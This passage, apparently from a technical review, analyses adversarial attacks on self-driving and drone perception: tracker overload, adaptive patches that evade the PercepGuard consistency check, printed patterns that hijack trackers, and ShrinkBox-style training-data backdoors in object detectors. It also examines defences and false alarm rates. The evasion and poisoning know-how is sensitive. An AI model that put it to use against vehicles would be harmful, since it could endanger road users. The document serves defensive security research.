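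Delays far shorter than these can be dangerous. In a simulated intersection with a stalled vehicle, Muller and colleagues found that a delay of 0.27 seconds was enough to make the Autoware driving software brake violently when its LiDAR detected the vehicle at the last moment, or crash when rain blinded the LiDAR.

The attack requires knowing which detector the car uses, because a pattern computed for one detector did not overload another, even a different size of the same model. It also requires that surfaces suitable for projection fill at least half of the camera's view. A street lined with buildings may have enough of them, but an open highway usually won't.

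The newer detectors take the same time however many objects they report, so the attack can slow only the tracker. When Gu and colleagues changed every pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, total processing with the tracker ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal, and ByteTrack missed no deadlines. With changes of up to 32 steps and YOLOv10, ByteTrack missed its deadline in 62% of frames, and two other trackers missed it in every frame. It is hard to say which result is closer to a real attack, because a projector can change a surface by far more than 32 steps but cannot change every pixel in the scene.

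A consistency check does not protect against overload attacks, because it depends on the same delayed boxes. If each frame took 1.79 seconds, five frames would take about 9 seconds, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover about 90 metres in that time. The false class would usually be late too, since it comes from the same software. Overload is therefore mainly a separate way to make the car fail. It would help a wrong label get past the check only if the planner received classes directly from the detector, before the tracker had finished.

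### A defence that keeps the tracker on time

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts limits inside the tracker, where the false tracks accumulate. It monitors measures such as the number of tracks, the number of new tracks and the share of boxes that match an existing track. When these become abnormal, it limits how many tracks can start in each frame. If they are abnormal in at least three of five frames, it also deletes tracks that meet at least two of three criteria (young, rarely matched, low in confidence). It always caps the number of tracks and boxes that enter each round of matching, at levels taken from unattacked video.

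That permanent cap guaranteed that matching took no more than 564 comparisons per frame in the main test, however many false boxes arrived. The cap doesn't limit other work, such as predicting where each track will go next.

Gu and colleagues tested the defence against a version of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer, using a standard set of pedestrian videos. The attack raised the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracker's time per frame from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The full defence cut the tracker's time to 6.3 milliseconds and reduced the share of frames in which the whole pipeline took longer than 50 milliseconds from 100% to 0.7%. On unattacked video, the defence added about a millisecond per frame and slightly increased the number of missed objects.

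But a car using this defence would get its tracking results on time with almost everyone missing from them. Under attack, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 boxes that annotators had drawn around real people, while the undefended tracker missed 8,263 and added almost 190,000 false boxes.

This is particularly bad for a track classifier, because a new track can be deleted just for being young and having few matches. In one run, the deletion rule was active in 341 of 400 frames and removed all 1,361 tracks that began in those frames, so none of them could have reached the four or five boxes that the classifier needs. With a gentler rule that spared tracks in their first frame, more than 95% of the real boxes were still missed, because the attack had also corrupted the detector's output.

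Gu and colleagues argue that prompt but poor output gives other safety systems a chance to react, whereas a stalled tracker leaves the planner working from outdated information about the road. They don't claim to restore the lost objects. The prompt output helps only if the car treats the overload itself as an alarm, which the counts that TrackShield already monitors could trigger. It is uncertain whether they would do so against an attacker who knew about the defence, because the tested attack was computed against the undefended tracker, and Gu and colleagues did not evaluate one designed to keep the counts normal.

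## The balance between false alarms and missed attacks

An attack detector can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm about an ordinary truck, or it can miss an attack that makes the car misclassify a truck. Designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate measured at the same detector setting.

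### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack has changed the class | Detected attack (true positive) | Missed attack (false negative) |
| No attack | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Both standard rates divide one cell of this table by the total of its row:

detection rate = detected attacks / (detected attacks + missed attacks)

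false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)

Neither the false-alarm rate nor the missed-attack rate depends on how common attacks are, because the first uses only clean images and the second only attacked ones. This makes the rates convenient for comparing defences in a laboratory, but they don't show on their own how many false alarms and missed attacks a car would experience in traffic.

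The top row contains only attacks that have already fooled the detector, and many attempts never get that far. Man and colleagues therefore also report how often the attacker beats the detector and the check together:

attack success rate = misclassification rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a patch changes the class of 80 out of 100 objects, and the check flags 90% of those 80. The check catches 72 and misses 8, so the attack success rate is 8% of all 100 objects.

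A low attack success rate can come from a good defence or a poor attack. In the road tests, Man and colleagues counted an attack as effective if the wrong class lasted three frames in a row. Stop signs projected onto the truck met this criterion in only 20% of attempts. The check caught all of them, but four in five attempts would have failed without it.

Attacks that showed pictures of people on the truck's monitor succeeded more often. The detector accepted 63.2% of the pictures and the check flagged 83.3% of those, for an attack success rate of 10.6%. These percentages are consistent with the detector accepting 12 of 19 attempts and the check flagging 10 of those 12. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 12 is about 55% to 95%, too wide to tell whether the check is good or mediocre. Across all the road tests, the check flagged 43 of 45 attacks, which gives a narrower interval of about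 85% to 99%.

The formula is also useful for checking published tables. For simulated attacks that could alter most of the scene, Man and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 88.08% and a detection rate of 42.35% on BDD100K. The formula then gives an attack success rate of 50.8%, but the paper reports 62.7%. Unless the rates cover different sets of objects, at least one of the three is wrong.

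### A yes-or-no comparison or a threshold

By default, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever the detector's class differs from the track classifier's top-scoring class, however close the classifier's scores are. Suppose the classifier gives a track 45% for car, 40% for truck, 9% for bus, 5% for person and 1% for bicycle. If the detector's class is truck, PercepGuard raises an alarm, even though truck scored only five percentage points below car.

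The alternative is to raise an alarm only if the classifier's score for the detector's class falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, a "truck" label that the classifier scores at 40% passes, while a "person" label scored at 5% raises an alarm. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. With five classes whose scores add up to 100%, a threshold of 50% flags everything that the yes-or-no rule flags and usually more. A threshold of 20% never flags anything that the yes-or-no rule would pass, because the highest of five scores cannot be below 20%.

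A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a check's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. Both rates are zero at one end of the curve, where the check never raises an alarm, and 100% at the other, where it always does. A useful check's curve rises steeply from the zero end, which means the check can detect most attacks while false alarms are still rare.

Guessing produces a straight diagonal line between the two ends. A track classifier that picked one of five classes at random would disagree with the detector four times in five, whether or not there was an attack. Its detection rate and false alarm rate would therefore both be 80%.

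The yes-or-no rule gives a single point on this plot. Man and colleagues tested it with the object detector Faster R-CNN and measured a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. They then tried 20 thresholds to trace a curve, but describe those results as preliminary.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) illustrates the same choice with a different score, which measures how well a detector's boxes and classes agree with those from a second network that outlines objects. Low scores suggest an attack. On the paper's driving images, a cut-off of 0.75 would flag some clean images, while a cut-off of 0.2 would miss some attacked ones.

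Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for guessing. Chen and colleagues report values as high as 0.999, but a check could have that AUC and still detect no attacks until its false alarm rate reached 0.1%, as long as it detected all of them from there on. It would be useless to anyone who needed fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 objects. False alarm rates below 0.1% matter most for a car, but Chen and colleagues' test can't measure them because it used 1,000 clean images, so a single false alarm is already 0.1%.

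### Why almost every alarm would be false

If attackers change the class of one in every 100,000 tracks, 10 million tracks will include 100 attacked ones. A check with a 99% detection rate flags 99 of them. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 500,000 unattacked tracks, so about one alarm in 5,000 is real.

In general, if p is the share of tracks with a successful attack, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

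share of alarms that are real = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If the true figure were one in a million, about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. In the table, the figure stays at one in 100,000 while the check varies.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 80% | 5% | 1 in 6,300 |
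| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 0.001% | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of 50 raises the share of alarms that are real by nearly the same factor, while lowering the detection rate from 99% to 80% barely changes that share. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate must be about as low as the share of tracks that are attacked.

Security researchers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if a monitor detected all 20, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare the thing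 tested for is.

A false alarm rate of 5% would produce frequent alarms in a car. The BDD100K tracking videos that Man and colleagues drew on contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or about 81 objects per clip. If 5% of those objects caused a false alarm, the car would get about four alarms per clip, or six a minute. This is a rough estimate, because most of the objects are cars and the 5% is an average over five classes. A check could reduce the number of alarms by skipping objects far from the car's path or ignoring confusion between cars and trucks, but it would have to remove nearly all of the alarms for a driver to tolerate the rest.

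A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it flags 95% of attacks and 1% of ordinary objects, and the car responds only when both checks raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are real then rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 54, and the combined detection rate falls only to 94%. The gain will be much smaller if the same occluded object or badly drawn bounding box confuses both checks.

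### Testing the same track again and again

The 5% is a rate per track, but PercepGuard repeats its test with every new box, and a single disagreement is enough for an alarm. If each test had an independent chance F of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n tests would be

1 − (1 − F)^n

An average BDD100K track has 25 boxes, so testing at every box from the fifth onward gives 21 tests. If F is 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a track would be 66%.

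The tests are far from independent, because each one uses nearly the same boxes as the last and the network carries its state forward. If the classifier gets a track right at the tenth box, it will probably get it right at the eleventh. If the 5% holds for the last test on a track, the chance of a false alarm at some point during the track is at least 5% and could be much higher. Man and colleagues derive their false alarm rate from the classifier's accuracy on tracks and do not report how many unattacked tracks would cause an alarm at some point.

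*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) counts false alarms in the stricter way. It applies PercepGuard's idea to boats approaching a port. A shore camera supplies the class and radar would supply the motion, though the tests used recorded transponder tracks in place of radar. The defence checks each boat every 60 seconds against limits on its speed and on how fast it closes in, and a single breach flags the whole approach. Reifschneider set each limit to flag 5% of innocent approaches, counted this way. On new data, 4.9% broke at least one of the two limits.

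A car could use the same method to choose a threshold. It could also wait for several disagreements in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, three in a row would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 sets of three tests, and waiting for them would delay the alarm by two frames. But a steady error would trigger the alarm as easily as an attack would. For example, a parked car might look narrow for a whole second because a van hides half of it. When Man and colleagues combined single-frame results from two rival defences, using the share of suspicious frames worked better than using the longest run of them.

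### The false alarm rate moves with the data

A false alarm rate depends on both the check and the recordings used to test it. Man and colleagues report three such rates, and *PhySense* reports a fourth from an independent test.

| Training data | Test data | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 5% |
| Carla simulator | Carla simulator | 8% |
| Carla simulator | BDD100K | 17% |
| *PhySense* comparison | nuScenes, KITTI and Carla | 23.3% |

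The 8% error seems to come from the detector. The track classifier was right 95% of the time with the simulator's own boxes and 92% with boxes that YOLOv3 drew on the simulated images. Man and colleagues point out that YOLOv3 was trained on real photographs, which simulated images do not quite resemble. Adding the ego vehicle's speed or the object's relative speed left accuracy at about 92%.

On real traffic, the simulator-trained network's false alarm rate rose to 17% and its detection rate for small patches fell from 99.6% to 92%, even though the attacker was unaware of the defence. Moving the detection threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, whereas unfamiliar data can worsen this trade-off at every threshold, so that no threshold restores the original performance.

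This affects how to read the road tests, which also used a network trained on the simulator. Man and colleagues report the attacks it caught but no false alarm rate, although they had recordings from driving the same area without the monitor. The closest available figure is the 17%, which may not carry over because the road version also used the car's speed. The paper's abstract pairs a 5% false alarm rate with 99% detection of adaptive attackers, but for the largest patches the 99% comes from the simulator version, whose false alarm rate was 8%.

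The false alarm rate also varies widely between kinds of object. In the port study, it was 4.9% overall, but 12.3% for recreational boats and zero for fishing and sailing boats. The selection of tracks mattered even more. To build simulated attacks, Reifschneider needed innocent approaches that came close to the port and had enough position reports. The closing-speed test flagged 27% of these before the simulated attack began, compared with 6% in a broader set of innocent approaches. If cars behave similarly, the false alarm rate could be highest for nearby objects with long tracks, which matter most for planning.

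### What the independent test shows

In the *PhySense* comparison, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks, not far below the original results, but its false alarm rate was much higher. Yu and colleagues attribute the classifier's errors to a bias towards vehicles and to missing frames that look like fast motion, both of which help to explain the higher rate.

A bias towards vehicles can raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A classifier that answered "car" for every track would catch every car that an attacker had relabelled as a person, but it would also raise a false alarm for every real person. The simulated attacks in the original paper all turned cars into people, so their detection rates could not have revealed such a bias. Yu and colleagues also attacked pedestrians and cyclists, and PercepGuard named the true class of only 72.7% of the attacked objects. In about 23%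 of the attacks, the track classifier set off an alarm by disagreeing with the detector, but its own answer was also wrong.

Missing frames could be a bigger problem on the road than in this test. Yu and colleagues used a tracker that links boxes by their overlap. Zhang and colleagues showed that a wrong label can break the track in trackers that also compare classes, so an attack that works only some of the time might create the gaps that cause errors in the track classifier.

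The set-up was partly comparable. Yu and colleagues kept the original settings, detector and tracking method but used different recordings and attacks. They included only objects that the detector had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly during it, which is a sensible way to measure detection.

The main obstacle is training on boxes that attacks had distorted. The researchers' own defence had a false alarm rate of about 5% on nuScenes and Carla and no false alarms on KITTI, so a check could do well on these recordings. However, that defence had far more evidence to work with than boxes.

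The 23.3% is therefore poor evidence of how a carefully trained PercepGuard would perform. But the 5% isn't a reliable forecast for a new city or a new camera either. Man and colleagues' own transfer test produced 17%, which suggests that the rate could rise a lot even if the training is sound. A fairer repeat would train PercepGuard on clean boxes from the new datasets and report false alarms separately for each class.

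### What the car should do after an alarm

Man and colleagues recommend that the check send the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object, because ignoring it would be dangerous whether the alarm was true or false. If the alarm is false, the object labelled "person" may well be a person. If it is true, the mislabelled truck is still on the road, and a car that ignored it could drive into it. Ignoring the object would be right only if an attacker had made the car detect something that wasn't there, and a disagreement between class and track does not establish that.

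Replacing the detector's class with the track classifier's class is more attractive, and Yu and colleagues designed *PhySense* to do this with its own evidence. It named the true class of at least 98% of attacked objects in their dataset tests. Rarity is again the difficulty. With a 5% false alarm rate and one attacked track in 100,000, automatic correction would spoil about 5,000 correct labels for each one it repaired. If the system corrects a share C of attacked labels, correction reduces the total number of wrong labels only when

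p × C > (1 − p) × F

With C at 98% and F at 5%, attackers would have to alter about one track in 20 before correction fixed more labels than it spoiled. With PercepGuard's figures from the independent test, they would have to alter about one in four. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not. But weighting them by harm wouldn't clearly favour correction, because some of the spoiled labels would belong to pedestrians.

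Man and colleagues suggest a more cautious design, which would combine the track classifier's confidence with other evidence, such as shape and colour, to work out the true class. They did not test this design or study the planner, so their results do not show how any response to an alarm would affect the driving.

Slowing down on a highway gives the attacker part of what he wanted, even though it seems like a safe default. If one alarm in 5,000 is real, a response is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents in a real attack is about 5,000 times the harm it causes in a false alarm. Checking a laser scan that the car already has could easily meet that standard. Easing off the accelerator to widen the gap might also meet it, but an emergency stop in fast traffic almost certainly would not.

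The planner could also allow for the object being either a truck or a person, and choose a manoeuvre that is safe in both cases. This may be fairly simple for the truck on the highway. Its measured position and speed do not depend on its label, and if it stays 30 metres ahead at the car's own speed, the car needs to keep a safe following distance whichever label is correct. A stationary object at the kerb is harder, because a person might step into the road while a parked vehicle would stay where it is.

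Handing the decision to a human driver works only if alarms are rare. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, and noted that burglars prefer to defeat alarm systems in the daytime, when false alarms have made the staff careless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer networks, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detection system useless. It proposes policies of waiting before acting. A network administrator may have time to wait, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres every tenth of a second.

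## Attackers who know how the defence works

Most of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who tried only to change the class. They had no reason to alter the boxes, so the boxes stayed roughly the same, which made the attack detectable. An attacker who knows about the check will try to change the boxes too.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows how the defence works. Man and colleagues published PercepGuard's source code, and other researchers have since used it to design an attack. A carmaker would probably keep its own version private, but anyone can buy the car and reverse-engineer its software. In *FlyTrap*, a study of attacks on camera drones, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers will do this with drones. Every car of the same model would run the same check, so a pattern that fools one car may fool them all.

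A test against an attacker who doesn't know about the check therefore measures only whether an attack designed for something else happens to leave traces in the boxes. Measuring how hard those traces are to remove requires a test against an adaptive attacker. An adaptive attack that succeeds shows that the check has a weakness, but one that fails doesn't prove the check is sound, because the researchers may have searched badly.

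### Three demands on one patch

Man and colleagues express the adaptive attacker's problem as a sum that he tries to make as small as possible:

size of the change + a × detector loss + b × track loss

The size of the change is the total alteration to the pixels over all frames. The sum includes it because large changes need brighter and more expensive equipment. The detector loss is the detector's highest confidence in any class other than the attacker's target, minus its confidence in the target, taken from the frame where this difference is largest. When the loss is below zero, the detector reports the target class in every frame.

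The track loss is calculated in the same way from the track classifier's scores. If the classifier gives an attacked track 78% for car and 5% for person, the track loss is 0.73, and the attacker has to bring it down to zero. The constants a and b set how much each loss counts. For an unaware attacker, b is zero, so the track loss has no effect. ADC, an attack published in 2022, uses a similar objective against checks that compare an object with the rest of the scene.

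The attacker can't set the boxes directly. The detector computes them from the same pixels that determine the class, so a single pattern must make it both classify the car as a person and draw a tall, narrow box around a wide object. Man and colleagues found that the changes needed for one effect do not always help with the other, and that the two can be incompatible.

Moving the box is harder than reshaping it. A patch on a truck travels with the truck and covers none of the road beside it, so it can do little to make the box drift towards the kerb as a pedestrian's would. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need that drift. Man and colleagues point out that when the self-driving car follows a vehicle at a steady distance, the vehicle can pass for a pedestrian in front of a stopped car if the vehicle's box has the right shape.

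The tracker can hinder an attack that changes a box's shape suddenly. Giving a car's box the proportions of a person leaves an IoU of about 0.25 with the original box. A tracker that requires more overlap than that would treat the narrow box as a new object. The attacker would then have to narrow the box gradually or have the pattern running before the camera first detects the vehicle. The simulated attacks altered every frame, so they never had to change the box's shape partway through a track.

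### How much it helps to know the defence

Man and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on BDD100K videos, using square patches to make YOLOv3 misread cars as people. The check used only bounding boxes. Patch sizes are given in pixels of YOLOv3's 416 × 416 input image.

| Attacker | Patch size | Misclassification rate | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 20 × 20 | 83.47% | 99.63% | 0.3% |
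| Unaware | 40 × 40 | 89.41% | 100% | 0% |
| Unaware | 60 × 60 | 92.94% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 20 × 20 | 73.25% | 98.74% | 0.92% |
| Adaptive | 40 × 40 | 80.49% | 90.33% | 7.78% |
| Adaptive | 60 × 60 | 87.6% | 85.67% | 12.55% |

Larger patches made the unaware attackers better at changing the class but no better at avoiding the alarm. The adaptive attackers improved at both, succeeding against about one car in 110 with the smallest patch and against one in eight with the largest.

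Because the two jobs conflict, the adaptive attackers changed the class less often than the unaware ones at every patch size. The gap is 10 percentage points for the smallest patch and 5 for the largest, which suggests that a larger patch leaves more room to do both.

A 60 × 60 patch fills only 2% of the image, but Man and colleagues note that it would completely cover the back of most cars in the dataset. Although the attacker could therefore choose nearly everything the camera captured of the car, the check still flagged six out of seven successful misclassifications, a respectable result for a classifier that takes four numbers per frame as input.

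In some respects, the result is also a best case for the defence. The test used one search method with a limited number of steps, and a better search could only lower the detection rate. The 12.55% is an average over cars that the attacker did not select. Someone with copies of both networks can work out beforehand which vehicles and patterns get past them, and use only those. One in eight is poor odds for a single attempt, but it would give such an attacker many combinations to choose from. However, the simulation favoured the attacker by placing every pixel exactly as computed, which no screen or printer can do.

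Testing the network on unfamiliar data lowered its detection rate almost as much as the largest patch did. On BDD100K, the network Man and colleagues trained in the simulator detected 87% of adaptive attacks with the smallest patch, while the one trained on BDD100K detected 98.74%.

On the road, the check flagged every adaptive attack that changed the class. The detector accepted the adaptive patterns in 45.5% of attempts with the monitor and 20% with the projector. Man and colleagues explain that physical noise made the boxes jump around, and that trying to steer them made this worse. The attacks may therefore have failed to evade the check as much because the boxes are hard to steer with this equipment as because the check works well.

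These road tests are also weak evidence about adaptive attackers because the patches were only 20 × 20 pixels and the road version of the check also used the car's speed. In simulation, the check had already caught nearly 99% of adaptive attacks at that patch size, and the road tests did not include the size that had started to work in simulation. The number of attempts was probably small too, since 45.5% would fit five successes in 11.

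### Giving the attacker room to move the box

Man and colleagues also simulated a projector powerful enough to change more than half of the image, covering everything in view except the sky. The detection rate on BDD100K with boxes alone fell to 42.35%.

The misclassification rate was 88.08%, barely higher than the 87.6% for the largest patch. The researchers explain that pixels away from the car do little to change its class but make it easier for the attacker to shift the car's box. The track classifier was the same in both tests, yet it accepted most of the false tracks once the attacker could use the surroundings, so much of the protection in the patch tests must have come from keeping the attacker's pattern on the car.

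The printed attack success rate for this test is 62.7%, but the formula gives 50.8%. The misclassification rate cannot be the only error, because it would have to be 109% to produce the printed figure. If the detection rate is wrong, the correct value would be about 29%, which would make the result even worse for the defence. At least half of the attacks got through whichever success rate is correct.

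In the simulator, where the check also had the ego vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed, it detected 96.91% of the large-area attacks. The printed success rate is again inconsistent with the formula, at 1.9% instead of 2.8%. This may be a copying error, because the paper also prints 1.9% for an attack on the camera and LiDAR together, where it matches the formula. At either rate, few of the large-area attacks succeeded.

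Man and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to the speed measurements, which the attacker could not alter. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The test on real video had five classes and used image segmentation to choose the area open to attack, while the simulator test had three classes and used LiDAR distances. Measuring how much of the 55-point difference comes from the speeds would require a simulator test without them.

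### Attacks that leave the class alone

Other researchers have tested PercepGuard against attacks that move or resize a bounding box without changing its class, which it was not built to detect. The tests are still relevant because Man and colleagues suggested in their discussion that PercepGuard might also catch tracker hijacking, since an attacker using a patch fixed to an object would struggle to keep the false motion consistent.

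Xie and colleagues attacked drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the tracker's box around the person at a constant size, so it flies closer when the box shrinks. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker lock on to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then approaches until the attacker can catch it with a net gun or it crashes into the umbrella.

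The researchers gave the last ten boxes to the published track classifier and counted an alarm whenever its output was anything other than "pedestrian". They then repeated the attack with a pattern computed to keep the box in human proportions. They ran similar tests on VOGUES, a defence that also examines a person's pose. The table gives the alarm rates, averaged over four trackers.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary umbrella | Basic attack | Consistency-aware attack |
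|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard almost never detected the attack once the box had the right shape. Keeping that shape did not weaken the attack. The researchers' measure of how well the attack shrinks the box averaged 53.6% over the four trackers without the shape constraint and about 57% with it.

This is because the attacker's two tasks no longer conflict. There really is a person behind the umbrella, and the attacker wants the box to shrink but still look like a person's, as it would if the person were walking away. Making the system misread a truck as a person is much harder, so the 2.8% shouldn't be read as PercepGuard's detection rate for the attacks it was designed to catch.

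The test has two limits. It used drone video, whereas PercepGuard was designed for cars, though the low false alarm rate and 60.7% detection of the basic attack suggest that PercepGuard worked tolerably well on drone video. Xie and colleagues also showed the evasion only on recorded video. Their printed umbrellas fooled commercial drones, but they did not use the consistency-aware version in those tests.

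VOGUES held up better. Xie and colleagues still count the result as a success for their attack, because an ordinary umbrella set off more alarms than their pattern did. A drone that is supposed to work in the rain would need a more tolerant check, which might let the attack through. This is a fair objection to using VOGUES on drones, but it is weaker evidence of evasion, since the alarm still sounded more than half the time and would warn an operator who distrusts all umbrellas. With one of the four trackers, the attack also set off slightly more alarms than the ordinary umbrella. Xie and colleagues reconstructed the pose model themselves, because the VOGUES team had not released theirs.

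Against VOGUES, the pattern had to fool an object detector and a pose estimator as well as the tracker. The researchers attribute most of the remaining alarms to the detector, which the pattern did not fool reliably. The attack also weakened to an average of 48% on the same measure. The researchers argue that the approach would extend to *PhySense* if the pattern imitated human behaviour, but they did not test this.

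*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that got past PercepGuard without being designed to evade it. Two pieces of cardboard placed near a parked car made a LiDAR-based detector misjudge the car's position and heading. The prediction module then forecast that the parked car would pull out. In tests on recorded scenes, the planner suddenly braked, accelerated or changed lanes more than half the time.

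PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%). Its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is 5%, so even those four alarms may have been unrelated to the attack. Lou and colleagues' brief description of the test does not explain how they fed LiDAR boxes to a classifier built for image boxes. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the attack typically moved the parked car's box by less than a metre, and such a small movement is plausible for a car.

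The heading gave the attack away, because it sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. PercepGuard's four numbers do not include heading. Lou and colleagues built their own check around the largest turn that a real car could make between frames:

largest turn = speed × time between frames × tan(steering angle) / wheelbase

The researchers use a wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) of 2.5 metres and a maximum steering angle of 1 radian. With these values, a car moving at 1 metre per second can turn by at most about 18 degrees in half a second. Their check flags a scene when the heading changes by more than the limit in at least two frames.

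The check flagged 178 of the 400 scenes, which is much better than 4 in 400. Replacing the impossible states with predicted ones reduced the share of scenes with a forecast collision from 40% to 25%. However, the researchers designed the check around a flaw they had seen in their own attack. An attacker who knew about the check could try to keep the heading changes below its limit, and the researchers did not test such an attack.

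A newer attack produces smoother motion. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on a vehicle looks different as the viewing angle changes, which makes the vehicle's three-dimensional box drift towards the self-driving car's path. In one case the drift grew from 0.31 to 0.63 to 0.91 metres, and the self-driving car braked hard. The study relied on existing datasets and simulation. It lists temporal and physical consistency checks as possible defences, but comparing an object's class with its track would probably not flag a car that seems to be changing lanes.

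### Boxes corrupted in training

These attackers all target a properly trained detector. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also control the boxes by planting a backdoor, a learned response to a particular trigger. The detector behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, used a backdoor to make cars look farther away. They pasted a conspicuous patch onto some of the cars in the training images and shrank the annotated box around each one to match a car about 5 metres farther away. They kept each box's class and ratio of width to height the same.

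This is hard to notice because, under the pinhole formula, a box keeps its proportions as it shrinks with distance. The car in the earlier example is 20 metres away and has a box 75 pixels high and 90 wide. At 25 metres the box would be 60 pixels high and 72 wide. The ratio of width to height is 1.2 in both cases, and nothing about the smaller box is unusual for a car.

After the researchers altered 4% of the eligible cars in the training set, the backdoor worked on 96% of the triggered cars that they matched in the test images. The average error of a program that estimates distance from the boxes rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. Such an error could delay or prevent a collision warning.

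Shahzad and colleagues did not test PercepGuard, but it would have little evidence of the attack, because the detector labels the object "car" and the boxes have the shape of a car's. If the trigger appeared in the middle of a track, the car would seem to jump back 5 metres between two frames, and a check on physically possible speeds could catch that. There would be no jump if the trigger were present from the start, so the car's distance would have to be measured another way, such as by radar or a laser scan.

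Man and colleagues assume in their threat model that the car's own software is trustworthy, which is false if the detector has been poisoned. Poisoning could also remove the conflict that makes patches hard to design, because training data can teach a detector a false class and a matching false box together. ShrinkBox did not attempt this combination, so how well it would work is unknown.

### What a strong attack costs

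Man and colleagues argue that the attacks that worked in simulation would be too expensive for most people. Their 40-inch monitor produced a 20 × 20 patch at 5 metres. A 60 × 60 patch at that distance needs a 120-inch outdoor display, which they estimate would cost $40,000, extrapolating from the prices of three smaller displays.

The argument is stronger for the truck on the highway because the truck is farther away. A patch's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at 30 metres the same monitor would be only about 3 pixels across in the image from that camera. A longer lens would enlarge it, but few attackers can control which lens the victim's car uses.

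As a rule of thumb, the researchers say the projector brightness an attacker needs is proportional to the size of the pixel change, the surrounding light and the square of the distance. At night, their $180, 300-lumen projector could change pixels by a tenth of the full range from 2 metres. Getting past PercepGuard typically requires changing pixels by the full range. The researchers estimate that this would take a 9,000-lumen projector costing $13,000 at night from 3 metres, and a 75,000-lumen one costing $375,000 in daylight.

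The daylight estimate looks far too low. The researchers put daylight at 40,000 lux and their night-time scene at 30 lux, a factor of more than 1,300. Their own rule then gives

300 × 10 × (40,000 / 30) × (3 / 2)² = 9 million lumens

at 3 metres, or 120 times the projector they priced. By that rule, evading the check with a projector in daylight is out of the question at any realistic price.

A printed pattern reflects sunlight, so it doesn't have to outshine the sun. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) put a printed patch 29 inches square on the back of an ordinary sedan. The patch shifted the car's bounding box sideways, so that the tracker lost the real car. The attack worked in 77.5% of outdoor trials against the detector and tracker from Baidu's Apollo, with a success rate of 85% on a sunlit rooftop and 70% in the dim interior of a parking structure. The umbrellas in the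 drone study were also printed, by an online printing service.

An attacker can gain some control over bounding boxes at low cost, which weakens the claim that only expensive equipment can steer a box in the real world. The patch also doesn't need to cover the whole vehicle. In the dataset tests by Ma and colleagues, it took up an average of 12% of the target's pixels.

But it does not show that a cheap patch would defeat PercepGuard. Ma and colleagues did not alter the object's class or test their attack against a consistency check. Their attack needed fewer than three frames on average to break the track. An attacker who wants a truck to pass as a person must keep up both a false class and a believable false track for as long as the check runs. No one in these studies has done that with a printed patch on a moving vehicle. The cost argument is therefore strong for screens and projectors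 in daylight but unproven for printed patches.

### Making the camera less predictable

Man and colleagues concede that a sufficiently powerful attacker who knows everything can get past the check. They suggest, but did not test, randomly varying the camera's direction, its focal length or the car's speed so that the attacker could no longer compute in advance where the boxes would fall.

Randomly changing the camera's direction and focal length would make some features of a box harder to fake, but not others. Turning the camera moves every box in the image, which would disrupt an attack that depends on precise positions. Changing the focal length does not affect the ratio of width to height, so a false box with a person's proportions would keep them at every setting. The track classifier would also need the current settings as input, or the random changes would cause more false alarms.

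## Adding the car's own speed and other sensors

A pattern on the back of a truck can change the shape of the truck's bounding box without changing the speed of the car behind it. Man and colleagues therefore gave their track classifier motion context. Each box comes with two measurements from the car's other sensors, the car's own velocity and the object's velocity relative to the car.

### What a constant box leaves open

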